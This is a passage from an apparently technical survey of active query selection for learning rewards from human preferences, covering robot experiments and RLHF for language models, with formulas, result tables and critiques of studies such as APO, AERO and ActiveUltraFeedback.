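Lindner and colleagues illustrate their rule with a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps. The robot does not know how much the person likes a cherry, an apple, a pear or some corn. Because of walls and the step limit, only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends on the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods, although two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn, are enough.

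The mathematics behind this is simple. The expected return of a policy π is the sum, over all states s, of how often it visits the state times the state's reward:

G(π) = Σ f_π(s) r(s)

The difference between two policies is therefore

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s)) r(s)

States that both policies visit equally often cancel out. In the example, the difference comes down to r(apple) − r(corn). Suppose the three rewards are independent, with variance 9 for the cherry and 1 each for the apple and the corn. A rule that asks about the most uncertain reward would choose the cherry, which leaves the variance of the difference at 2. An exact rating of the apple would reduce it to 1.

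For larger problems, the algorithm draws several plausible reward functions from its current distribution and trains a policy for each. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and chooses the query with the highest information gain about that difference. Lindner and colleagues considered choosing queries to identify the best policy directly, but this would require a distribution over all policies and would use queries to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

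The method was tested on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner received 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows the average regret, which is how much less return the learned policy achieved than a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the questions were chosen | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
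| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Policy-focused rule, candidate policies retrained every time | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Policy-focused rule, candidate policies trained once | 7.6 | 12 |

Neither of the rules that ignored the policy did better than random choice. They selected clips from the whole corridor, while the policy-focused rule began with clips near the start and moved on as the robot learned to walk further. The policy-focused rule produced a reward model that led to better behaviour, though the model wasn't always more accurate overall. Each run took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other methods.

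With neural networks and comparisons, the advantage was less consistent. Across eight standard robotics tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, the method learned good policies faster on average. It was clearly better than random choice on Hopper, but worse on HalfCheetah. It also had more queries to choose from, because it could use clips from its candidate policies as well as from its main one. Lindner and colleagues suggest that much of the variation between tasks could come from which clips were available. Their method may also be poorly suited to learning a reward for other environments, since it ignores anything that doesn't matter in the current one.

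Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, start from a similar observation, that very different weights can lead to the same best path. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂ with best paths P₁ and P₂, they define the regret of choosing P₁ when w₂ is correct as

cost of P₁ under w₂ / cost of P₂ under w₂

They add the regret of the opposite mistake, multiply the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights, and ask about the pair of paths with the highest score. Suppose P₁ has a cost of 30 under the second set of weights, P₂ has a cost of 15 under the first, and the best path under each set has a cost of 10. The regrets are 30/10 = 3 and 15/10 = 1.5, so the sum is 4.5. If both sets of weights have the same best path, the sum is 2, the lowest possible, however much the weights differ. The rule selects the mistake that would be worst for the user, among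 those that still seem likely.

Wilde and colleagues compared the regret rule with information gain on three tasks, using ten questions and 200 simulated users per task. In a simple driving task with four features, the two rules did about equally well. With more features, the regret rule brought most users' paths close to the best by the eighth question. Information gain still left a median excess cost of about 5% at the tenth question, and up to 20% in the worst quarter of runs. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret rule found the best path for nearly every user after five questions, though its estimates of the weights were no more accurate than information gain's.

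Researchers often evaluate such methods by reporting how close the learned weights are to the true ones. In the simple driving task, that error was a poor predictor of performance in new traffic situations (correlation 0.28). The extra cost of the learned path in the original situation was a much better predictor (correlation 0.92). Neither measure was useful in the navigation task, because whether a user wants the robot to avoid one area is little help in predicting which routes they prefer through another.

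### Several questions at once

Updating the model and searching for a new query after every answer can keep the person waiting. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) presents a method that generates queries in batches to limit both the number of answers needed and the time spent generating queries.

Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs makes a poor batch, because they may be ten versions of the same question. Suppose that four reward functions are equally likely and the person always answers correctly. A question that separates rewards 1 and 2 from rewards 3 and 4 leaves two possibilities, and asking it again still leaves two. Following it instead with a question that separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 leaves only one. A batch method therefore has to account for overlap between questions, for example by shortlisting high-scoring pairs and choosing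 ones that differ from one another.

Even in a varied batch, the answer to the first question can't influence the choice of the second. This drawback matters most at the start, when each answer changes the model a lot.

### Choosing from recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues applied active querying to *offline* learning, where the robot never acts during training. The pairs come from existing recordings, and people or a program compare them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the same recordings, using the reward learned from the comparisons. This avoids the risk of running odd behaviour on a real robot to get feedback on it.

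Before comparing acquisition functions, they checked whether the usual test tasks needed a learned reward. In many of them, the reward made little difference. On one Hopper dataset, the algorithm scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 when every step had the same reward, because the recordings already showed competent behaviour and the algorithm imitated it. A good score on such a task therefore doesn't show how well the questions were chosen.

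They therefore concentrated on five tasks in which an uninformative reward did noticeably worse. A program answered the comparisons. The scores below are averages over three runs, on a scale where 0 is the result of a random policy and 100 is the result with the true reward.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
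|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks. According to the paper's discussion, it did so on all five, but in the reported results random choice did better in merging traffic. *Dropout* estimates uncertainty with a single network by switching off random parts of it and comparing the predictions. With dropout, the same two acquisition functions did worse than random choice in nine of ten cases. A poor estimate of uncertainty can therefore make active querying worse than random choice, probably because it keeps selecting pairs for the wrong reasons.

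Shin and colleagues also ran a small study with six people. Selecting queries by disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6 in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. However, each person first answered 100 random queries, and the algorithm then chose from those. The study therefore tested which answers were most useful to learn from, but it didn't save the participants any work.

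### Better models and better questions

Two projects from 2021 influenced how researchers now run these experiments. PEBBLE let the agent explore unfamiliar states before the first question, so that the early clips would show varied behaviour. It also recalculated the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changed. B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated labellers that make mistakes, let researchers test methods on imperfect answers.

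*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces Preference EKF, a method meant to better estimate a neural network's uncertainty. It represents the network's parameters by 200 numbers and keeps a normal distribution over them. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution without retraining on earlier answers. The algorithm can then draw a hundred reward models from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of each candidate query.

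Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 simulated tasks. Each method started with eight labelled pairs and then received 60 more answers, either to random questions or to questions chosen by information gain from a pool of 150,000. A program supplied the labels and made mistakes in roughly 5 to 15% of cases. To measure how quickly each reward model learned, they tracked how well it predicted held-out comparisons as the answers came in, and calculated the area under that curve.

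| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | Kalman filter on 200 numbers | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | Five separate networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | Normal distribution around the best fit | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Random samples of the final layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

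Choosing the questions helped the ensemble a great deal, but it helped Preference EKF so little that the difference could be due to chance. Preference EKF was still 0.05 ahead of the ensemble when both used chosen questions, and about 0.04 ahead when only the ensemble did. In this experiment, learning more from each answer helped more than choosing the questions.

The acquisition function also mattered. The two best methods, Preference EKF and last-layer sampling, did no better with chosen questions than with random ones when Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy. Shin and colleagues, by contrast, found that disagreement was the more reliable rule for ensembles. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Shin and colleagues had only three runs per task, so they don't show which rule is better in general.

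More accurate reward models did not lead to clearly better behaviour. Policies trained on rewards from the five active methods performed about equally well, and they matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. This may be partly because some tasks used kinds of recorded data for which Shin and colleagues had found that the reward hardly matters. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the labellers, since their method assumes a single person's taste.

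### How much each question shows

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tested query selection in a system that learns from several people with conflicting aims. In a version of HalfCheetah, one simulated teacher preferred speed and another preferred saving energy. The system normally picks pairs of segments at random. The alternative drew ten times as many pairs as needed and kept those with the highest entropy.

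Choosing by entropy was consistently but only slightly better than choosing at random, which still achieved most of the possible return. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which segments it contains. With 300 queries per teacher, segments of 1 or 35 steps led to faster learning at first, but progress soon levelled off. Segments of 50 steps overtook them and kept improving.

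The comparison is not quite fair to query selection. Entropy cannot distinguish epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the answers, and they did not report a test of information gain. The random pairs also came from experience that the agent had collected by seeking out unfamiliar states, as in PEBBLE, so even random questions were likely to show varied behaviour. The experiment held the number of questions constant, but Christiano and colleagues found that people take longer to judge longer clips, so 300 questions about 50-step segments would probably take more of a person's time than 300 about 35-step segments. The result comes from five runs in one simulated environment, with a program giving the answers.

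## Choosing which comparison to ask for: language models

A person can compare any two segments of a robot's behaviour, but comparing two responses from a language model only makes sense if they answer the same prompt. The learner therefore has to choose a prompt as well as a pair of responses. The learner never runs out of candidates, because the model can write new responses at any time.

### The contextual duelling bandit

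Theorists call this problem a *contextual duelling bandit*. The prompt is the context, the comparison is the duel, and "bandit" again means that each episode ends after one action. Every round has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives, or the learner picks one from a pool.
2. The learner picks two responses to it.
3. A labeller chooses the better one. Most of the theory assumes that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer.
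4. The learner updates its estimate of the reward, and often its policy too.

The right way to choose depends on the goal. One goal is low *regret*, the total amount by which the policy falls short of the best one over all rounds. If the best policy earns 5 on average and the learner's policy earns 3, 4, 5 and 5 in four rounds, the regret is 3. This goal makes sense when the labellers are also users, who get poor responses while the system learns. When a company pays people to label, only the final policy matters, and in this example it has no shortfall. Some researchers instead want a reward model that correctly predicts the winner of every pair.

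### What a random choice of prompts can miss

Developers usually pick prompts at random from a pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) that this can leave a serious error when there are far fewer labels than prompts. In their example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and each prompt has a better and a worse response. On every prompt but one, the better response scores 1 point higher on the first feature and the same on the second. On the remaining prompt, it scores 0.5 lower on the first feature and 0.87 higher on the second.

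A learner that picks prompts at random will probably never pick the odd one. Its labels then show that the first feature is good but contain no information about the second, so the fitted reward puts all its weight on the first. The resulting policy gives the worse response on the odd prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%.

Das and colleagues judge a policy by its shortfall on its worst prompt, which makes the error sound worse than it is. With 10,000 prompts, that shortfall is about 9 points of reward, but it affects only one prompt, so the average shortfall is about 0.001. The result matters most when rare prompts are important, as they might be in medicine.

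Their own method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and the pair together. It scores each pair by

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where z is the difference between the two responses' features and H is a matrix that grows with every answer, in the directions that the answer covers. The score is high for a pair whose features differ in a way that earlier questions have not covered, so APO would soon ask about the odd prompt. Das and colleagues prove that its worst shortfall falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. Four times as many labels therefore halve the bound. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry answers and a reward that is linear in features the learner already knows, such as the last layer of a language model. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

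They tested a batch version on small models with simulated labels. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a dialogue task with 2,000 labels, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs 60% of the time. However, they built the dialogue pool with 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs close to ties, and expected random choice to do badly on it. APO might have less of an advantage on an ordinary pool.

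### Choosing the right opponent

A common way to explore in bandit problems is *optimism*. The learner assumes that each uncertain action is as good as the data allow, then tries the one that looks best. If the action turns out worse than assumed, the learner has still learned something about it. In a duel, though, how much the learner learns also depends on which other action it is compared with.

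*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with only three responses. Response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0. An earlier optimistic algorithm measures each response against a fixed mixture that consists mostly of A. If nobody has compared B or C with A yet, either could be much better than A, so the algorithm favours both. But it draws both responses in each comparison from the same policy, so it keeps comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about A.

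Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this algorithm stays at least 0.5 below the best policy for as many as

e^(r_max/β) / 2

rounds. Here r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If r_max/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Taking one side of every duel from the original model doesn't solve the problem either. If that model nearly always gives a poor response, almost anything will beat it, and the learner can't tell a good response from the best one. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the policy of the previous round. The opponent then improves along with the learner, and they prove that regret grows no faster than

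T^((β+1)/(β+2))

times a factor that depends polynomially on the number of responses and the range of rewards. With β at 0.02, the exponent is 0.505, and with β at 1 it is 0.67. Earlier algorithms had an exponent of 0.5, but their bounds also grew exponentially with r_max/β.

The theorem assumes that answers to comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the list of responses is finite, and that there are no prompts. Even a short paragraph has an enormous number of possible versions, so a bound that grows with the square of that number can't predict how many labels a language model needs. The theorem is more useful for showing which opponents to avoid.

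Exploration may also be less necessary than these examples suggest. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can follow its current estimates, without optimism, and have regret that grows only as log T. This is possible because the KL penalty keeps every policy that could be best within a fixed ratio of the original model's probabilities, so the learner keeps sampling all the responses that might matter. The formula for the best policy shows that this ratio can be as high as e^(r_max/β), so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. In the paper's experiments, the greedy rule did about as well as more elaborate ones.

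### Getting every comparison right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many labels a learner needs to predict the better response in every pair of a fixed set. Das and colleagues' bound describes the hardest possible problem, while Zhao and Jun give the first label bound for this task that depends on the actual problem, particularly on how close the pairs are.

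Their starting point is that a learner can be unsure of the size of a gap and still know who wins. Suppose that it has estimated the reward gap in two pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Margin of error minus size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | −1 |
| Summaries | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

APO would select the jokes for comparison because their margin of error is larger. But the whole range for the jokes lies above zero, so the winner is already known. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule uses the last column, so it selects the summaries.

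The greedy rule can need far fewer labels when most pairs are easy. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule based only on the margin of error needs about d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun also present a more complicated algorithm and compare its label count with a lower bound that applies to every reliable method. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term of the count is at most 1.2 times this bound if no gap is larger than 2, and at most 19 times if no gap is larger than 5. The proof requires answers that did not influence the choice of questions, so the algorithm ends by asking all the questions from its main phase again.

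These results assume a reward that is linear in known features, no exact ties, and labellers who can answer the same question repeatedly and independently. The last assumption matters because near-ties take many answers to settle. When the rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, a labeller picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. It is also unclear how much a policy gains from getting near-ties right, since either response would do. In Zhao and Jun's experiments, their methods improved the accuracy of reward models and the quality of the best response picked from several. They leave open how a better reward model affects the language model trained against it.

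### Epistemic neural networks and Thompson sampling

The theory measures uncertainty with a matrix, which works for linear rewards but not for a whole neural network. Several recent systems instead use an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an additional input, an index z. Changing z changes the predicted reward, and the spread of predictions over many values of z measures epistemic uncertainty. In the simplest version, z selects one of several small output heads that share one large language model.

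Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built such a network with ten heads and compared four ways to choose two responses:

- *Passive* sampling takes two responses at random.
- *Boltzmann* exploration uses a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. It picks a response with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), so a low value of τ favours responses with a high predicted reward r.
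- *Infomax* picks the pair with the most disagreement between the heads.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws a head at random and takes the response with the highest score from that head. It then draws more heads until one of them ranks a different response first.

The next table shows how infomax and double Thompson sampling differ, using made-up scores from two heads.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 |
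|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 2 |

Infomax would select C and D for comparison because the two heads disagree more about that pair. One head predicts that C wins with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, while their predictions for A and B are 0.73 and 0.27. But both heads rank C and D below A and B, so comparing C with D can't affect which response the policy should give. Double Thompson sampling would select A and B. Lindner and colleagues ignored foods that could not change their robot's best route for the same reason.

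In the experiment, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro served as a simulated labeller. The researchers trained a second reward model on its labels and left Gemini Nano unchanged. To test each method, they had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each new prompt, took the one that the trained reward model scored highest, and calculated how often the simulated labeller would prefer it to an ordinary response.

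Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what passive sampling achieved with 30,000 labels while using only about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses that were never going to be the best. Boltzmann exploration did best among the methods that don't use an uncertainty estimate.

Dwaracherla and colleagues examined one prompt in detail to see why uncertainty helped. The simulated labeller preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. With double Thompson sampling, the reward model sometimes ranked the two in the wrong order, but its range of uncertainty still included the right order, and it later corrected the mistake, whereas the Boltzmann version made the same mistake and did not correct it.

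This test suits active selection particularly well. To pick the best of 100 responses, a reward model has to tell the very good ones apart, and random pairs rarely help with that because both responses come from the top ten less than 1% of the time.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues also trained the policy. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and compared four versions of RLHF.

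| Version | What the labeller compares | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the starting policy | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Random pairs from the latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The two responses out of 16 with the highest variance | After every 64 labels |

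The information-directed version uses an epistemic neural network with 100 heads, which together add less than 5% to the parameter count. Each head is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random network. The random networks make the heads differ from the start, and training on the answers gradually brings their predictions together. The algorithm then chooses a pair by the infomax rule.

One prompt was to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Neither a labeller nor the reward model would learn anything useful from the first pair.

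The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version's result with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes from online training and selection together, and Asghari and colleagues report that each contributed a large gain. Comparing the online and information-directed versions is the better test of selection, since the two train in nearly the same way.

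Offline and online training also differ in other ways. Online training used to collapse after a certain number of batches, and the team prevented this with an *affirmative nudge*. The policy's training signal is normally the predicted probability that a response wins, minus one half, and the nudge adds a small positive constant to it. The online versions also train the policy on more pairs for each label, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. Some of the saving may come from getting more training out of the same reward model.

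The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving in labels, with a million giving the same win rate as a billion collected offline. This projection comes from fitting a curve to each version's win rate. No experiment used more than 200,000 labels, so the offline curve had to be extended to 5,000 times that number. A small error in the shape of either curve would greatly change the projected saving.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels. It was trained on real human feedback, but it also scored the final policies, so the experiment could not detect a policy that exploited the reward model's errors. The saving may not carry over to methods such as DPO, since the team's attempts without a reward model did only somewhat better than offline RLHF.

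### When random pairs were just as good

Oh and colleagues tested selection in online DPO and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Their rule keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses are most unpredictable, then picks the pairs with the largest DPO margin. The baseline picks pairs at random from the same kind of pool.

They trained three small models to avoid harmful replies, with several judges in place of people. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model to the version before preference training, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the win rate for random pairs first, then for chosen pairs.

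| Judge | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (a weak reward model) | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
| Beaver (trained for safety) | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| Skywork (a strong reward model) | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

With the two strongest judges, choosing the pairs made little difference or did harm. With GPT-5-mini, random pairs gave better results than chosen pairs for all three models. Chosen pairs did much better in three cases, all with DeBERTa or Beaver. In those cases, the models trained on random pairs also lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on tests of general ability. Their results varied widely between runs, some of which had collapsed. Selection seems to have prevented the collapse, which is useful but different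 from learning more from each label.

A model can also reach a high win rate while its output collapses. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma with the Beaver judge, its replies shrank from about 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. A reward model that scores only safety may penalise an empty reply very little.

One cycle of actively choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds of computing, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time did not reliably reduce the labelling needed here, though three minutes of computing could be worthwhile if it saved an expert an hour of labelling.

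Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The rule does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the experiment provides little evidence against ensembles or Thompson sampling. It does show that random choice is a strong baseline when the policy generates fresh responses.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules that do use epistemic uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote a response. An epistemic neural network estimated the rewards, a selection rule picked two responses, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then used the finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

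Besides infomax and double Thompson sampling, they tested a third bandit rule, MaxMinLCB, which picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival and pairs it with the rival most likely to beat that response. They also proposed two rules that look for a large difference in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* takes the best response according to one draw from the network and the worst according to another. *DeltaUCB* takes the pair in which one response has the highest plausible probability of beating the other. In the example with responses A to D, these two rules would tend to compare A or B with C or D.

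The table shows the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning score is the average across four benchmarks, which test mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and conversation.

| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
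| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, all three bandit rules did worse than random choice. The two rules that select for large gaps did much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the bandit rules. The paper bases its claim to need only a sixth of the data on this result. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs.

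Melikidze and colleagues attribute the failure to the goal of the bandit rules. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response, and they succeed, so the dataset fills with pairs of good answers. DPO then has to make one response less likely even though it is almost as good as the one it makes more likely. A clearly worse response gives DPO a stronger contrast and a more reliable label.

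The method in the last row of the table raises doubts about the value of active selection. It pairs the answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes that the larger model's answer is always better. Nobody labels the pairs, yet the fine-tuned model gets the highest average score. Much of the benefit for DPO seems to come from pairing a good answer with a bad one, rather than from the judgement itself. However, this method gave by far the weakest reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. The rules that select for large gaps did well in all these tests.

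The approach reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of computing, since 30 models had to answer every prompt. A language model again provided the labels. The conversation benchmark accounted for about half or more of the fine-tuning gain from the two new rules.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues used online training on both sides of their comparison. Oh and colleagues' results therefore can't contradict the part of the saving that comes from fresh responses, and the dispute is only about how much selection adds to it.

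The measure of uncertainty explains some of the remaining difference. Asghari and colleagues used 100 heads to find pairs where more data could reduce the uncertainty, and Oh and colleagues had nothing comparable. But it can't explain all of the difference, because Melikidze and colleagues also used an epistemic neural network, and infomax still did worse than random choice for fine-tuning.

The candidate responses differed too. Thirty models of very different sizes produce many pairs with one good and one bad answer, so a rule that selects such pairs has many to choose from. Sixteen responses from the same policy are likely to be closer in quality. Random pairs from the current policy also change as it improves, which already keeps the comparisons relevant.

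Perhaps the most important difference is what the labels train. In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, each label helped train a reward model, which then scored many other responses. DPO learns only from the two responses in the pair, so their quality matters as well as the information in the label. In a single study, pairs chosen by Infomax produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs did, but a clearly worse fine-tuned model. The difference between the reward models was within the margin that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

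The same distinction helps explain why Zhao and Jun recommend near-ties while Melikidze and colleagues recommend large gaps. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they can ask about the same pair until the answer is clear. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, each prompt has only one judged pair, so a near-tie would often teach the policy to prefer the wrong response. *AERO* (2026) takes a middle course. It removes pairs that look ambiguous, then sends the labeller the response whose comparison with a chosen "anchor" response has the highest ensemble variance.

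## Letting a model answer the easier questions

Active querying selects comparisons for people to label and usually leaves the rest unlabelled. Another way to save human labels is to send people only the comparisons a model can't answer confidently, and to train on the model's own answers to the rest. The savings depend on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### How AERO splits a batch

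*AERO* applies the idea to online DPO, in which the policy trains on its own fresh responses. Its reward model is an ensemble of 20 small output heads on one shared network. Each round takes 128 prompts through six steps:

1. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt.
2. Each head votes for the response that it scores highest.
3. The algorithm measures how divided the vote on each prompt is, and splits the batch into a high-disagreement and a low-disagreement group.
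4. For each high-disagreement prompt, the labeller compares two of the responses.
5. For each low-disagreement prompt, the ensemble itself labels the pair for which its average prediction is most confident.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of label. The ensemble trains only on the labeller's answers.

The measure in step 3 is the *vote entropy*

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of heads that vote for response j. It is 0 if all 20 heads agree and 3.0 if every head prefers a different response.

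The dividing line comes from Otsu's method, a technique for separating light from dark areas in images. It tries every possible cut and keeps the one with the highest value of

w₀w₁(u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts on each side and u₀ and u₁ their average vote entropies. Suppose that five prompts have entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. A cut between 0.1 and 0.7 gives 0.14, and no other cut gives more than 0.08, so the last two prompts go to the labeller. The share therefore varies from batch to batch, and in practice it ranged from 19% to 66%. During the first eight rounds every prompt goes to the labeller, because the heads start out random and their votes mean little.

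AERO never trains the ensemble on model labels, which prevents a feedback loop. Suppose the ensemble gives A an 80% chance of beating B, then trains on its own label, "A wins". Its prediction moves towards 100%, although nobody has supplied any new information. Every head trains on the same label, so their predictions also move closer together. If the label was wrong, similar prompts now produce less disagreement and are less likely to reach the labeller, who could have corrected the mistake. With AERO's rule, the policy can still learn from a wrong model label, but that label can't make the ensemble more confident. The ablations did not include a version without this rule, so its contribution is unknown.

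### What the routing saved

The table compares AERO with online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of ensemble and also trains on some model labels. Each cell gives the number of answers from the labeller, followed by the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 64,000 / 12.9 | 45,300 / 14.2 | 31,500 / 15.3 |
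| Llama 3.2, 1B | 64,000 / 8.8 | 45,300 / 11.5 | 27,300 / 11.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 38,400 / 40.5 | 27,300 / 44.4 | 18,300 / 44.4 |

AERO needed less than half as many labels as online DPO and 30 to 40% fewer than SEA, and it scored at least as high as both. It used more compute than online DPO, about 160 GPU-hours compared with 67 for three runs of the smallest model.

The voting accounts for part of the saving. When the researchers sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random, the policy did worse at every number of labels. The exact cutoff seems to matter less. In a single run that always sent the 15% of prompts with the highest vote entropy, the policy reached a win rate of 66% with 10,400 labels, while the standard version reached 64 to 65% with about 27,000. Otsu's method may send far more prompts to the labeller than necessary.

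All the answers came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, rather than from people. It always gives the same answer to the same question, and it was also used to judge the win rates. AlpacaEval is a better test because it uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard, which also uses an outside judge, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with AERO and with online DPO scored 17.2 and 17.7 after a correction for style. The model they started from scored 17.0, so the test couldn't distinguish between the three.

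### Training a reward model on its own labels

Four years earlier, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) had used a reward model to label pairs of robot segments that nobody had compared, which AERO's rule forbids. The model then trained on these *pseudo-labels* together with the real ones. As a safeguard, SURF used a pseudo-label only if the model gave it a probability above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. A threshold of 0.95 gave worse results.

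Training on a pseudo-label that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 hardly changes its prediction for that pair, because the slope of the loss is only 0.01. The pseudo-label can have more effect when combined with the method's other technique, which takes a random shorter clip from each segment and keeps the label. If the model is less certain about the shorter clips, training on them moves its prediction for them closer to its prediction for the full segments.

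In a task where a robot arm opens a window, the method needed 400 queries to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. A program answered every query according to the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person's mistakes carry over into thousands of pseudo-labels.

In more recent work on simulated control, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) replaces people entirely with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model ranks three to five randomly chosen camera images at a time.

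### Dividing the work by expected benefit

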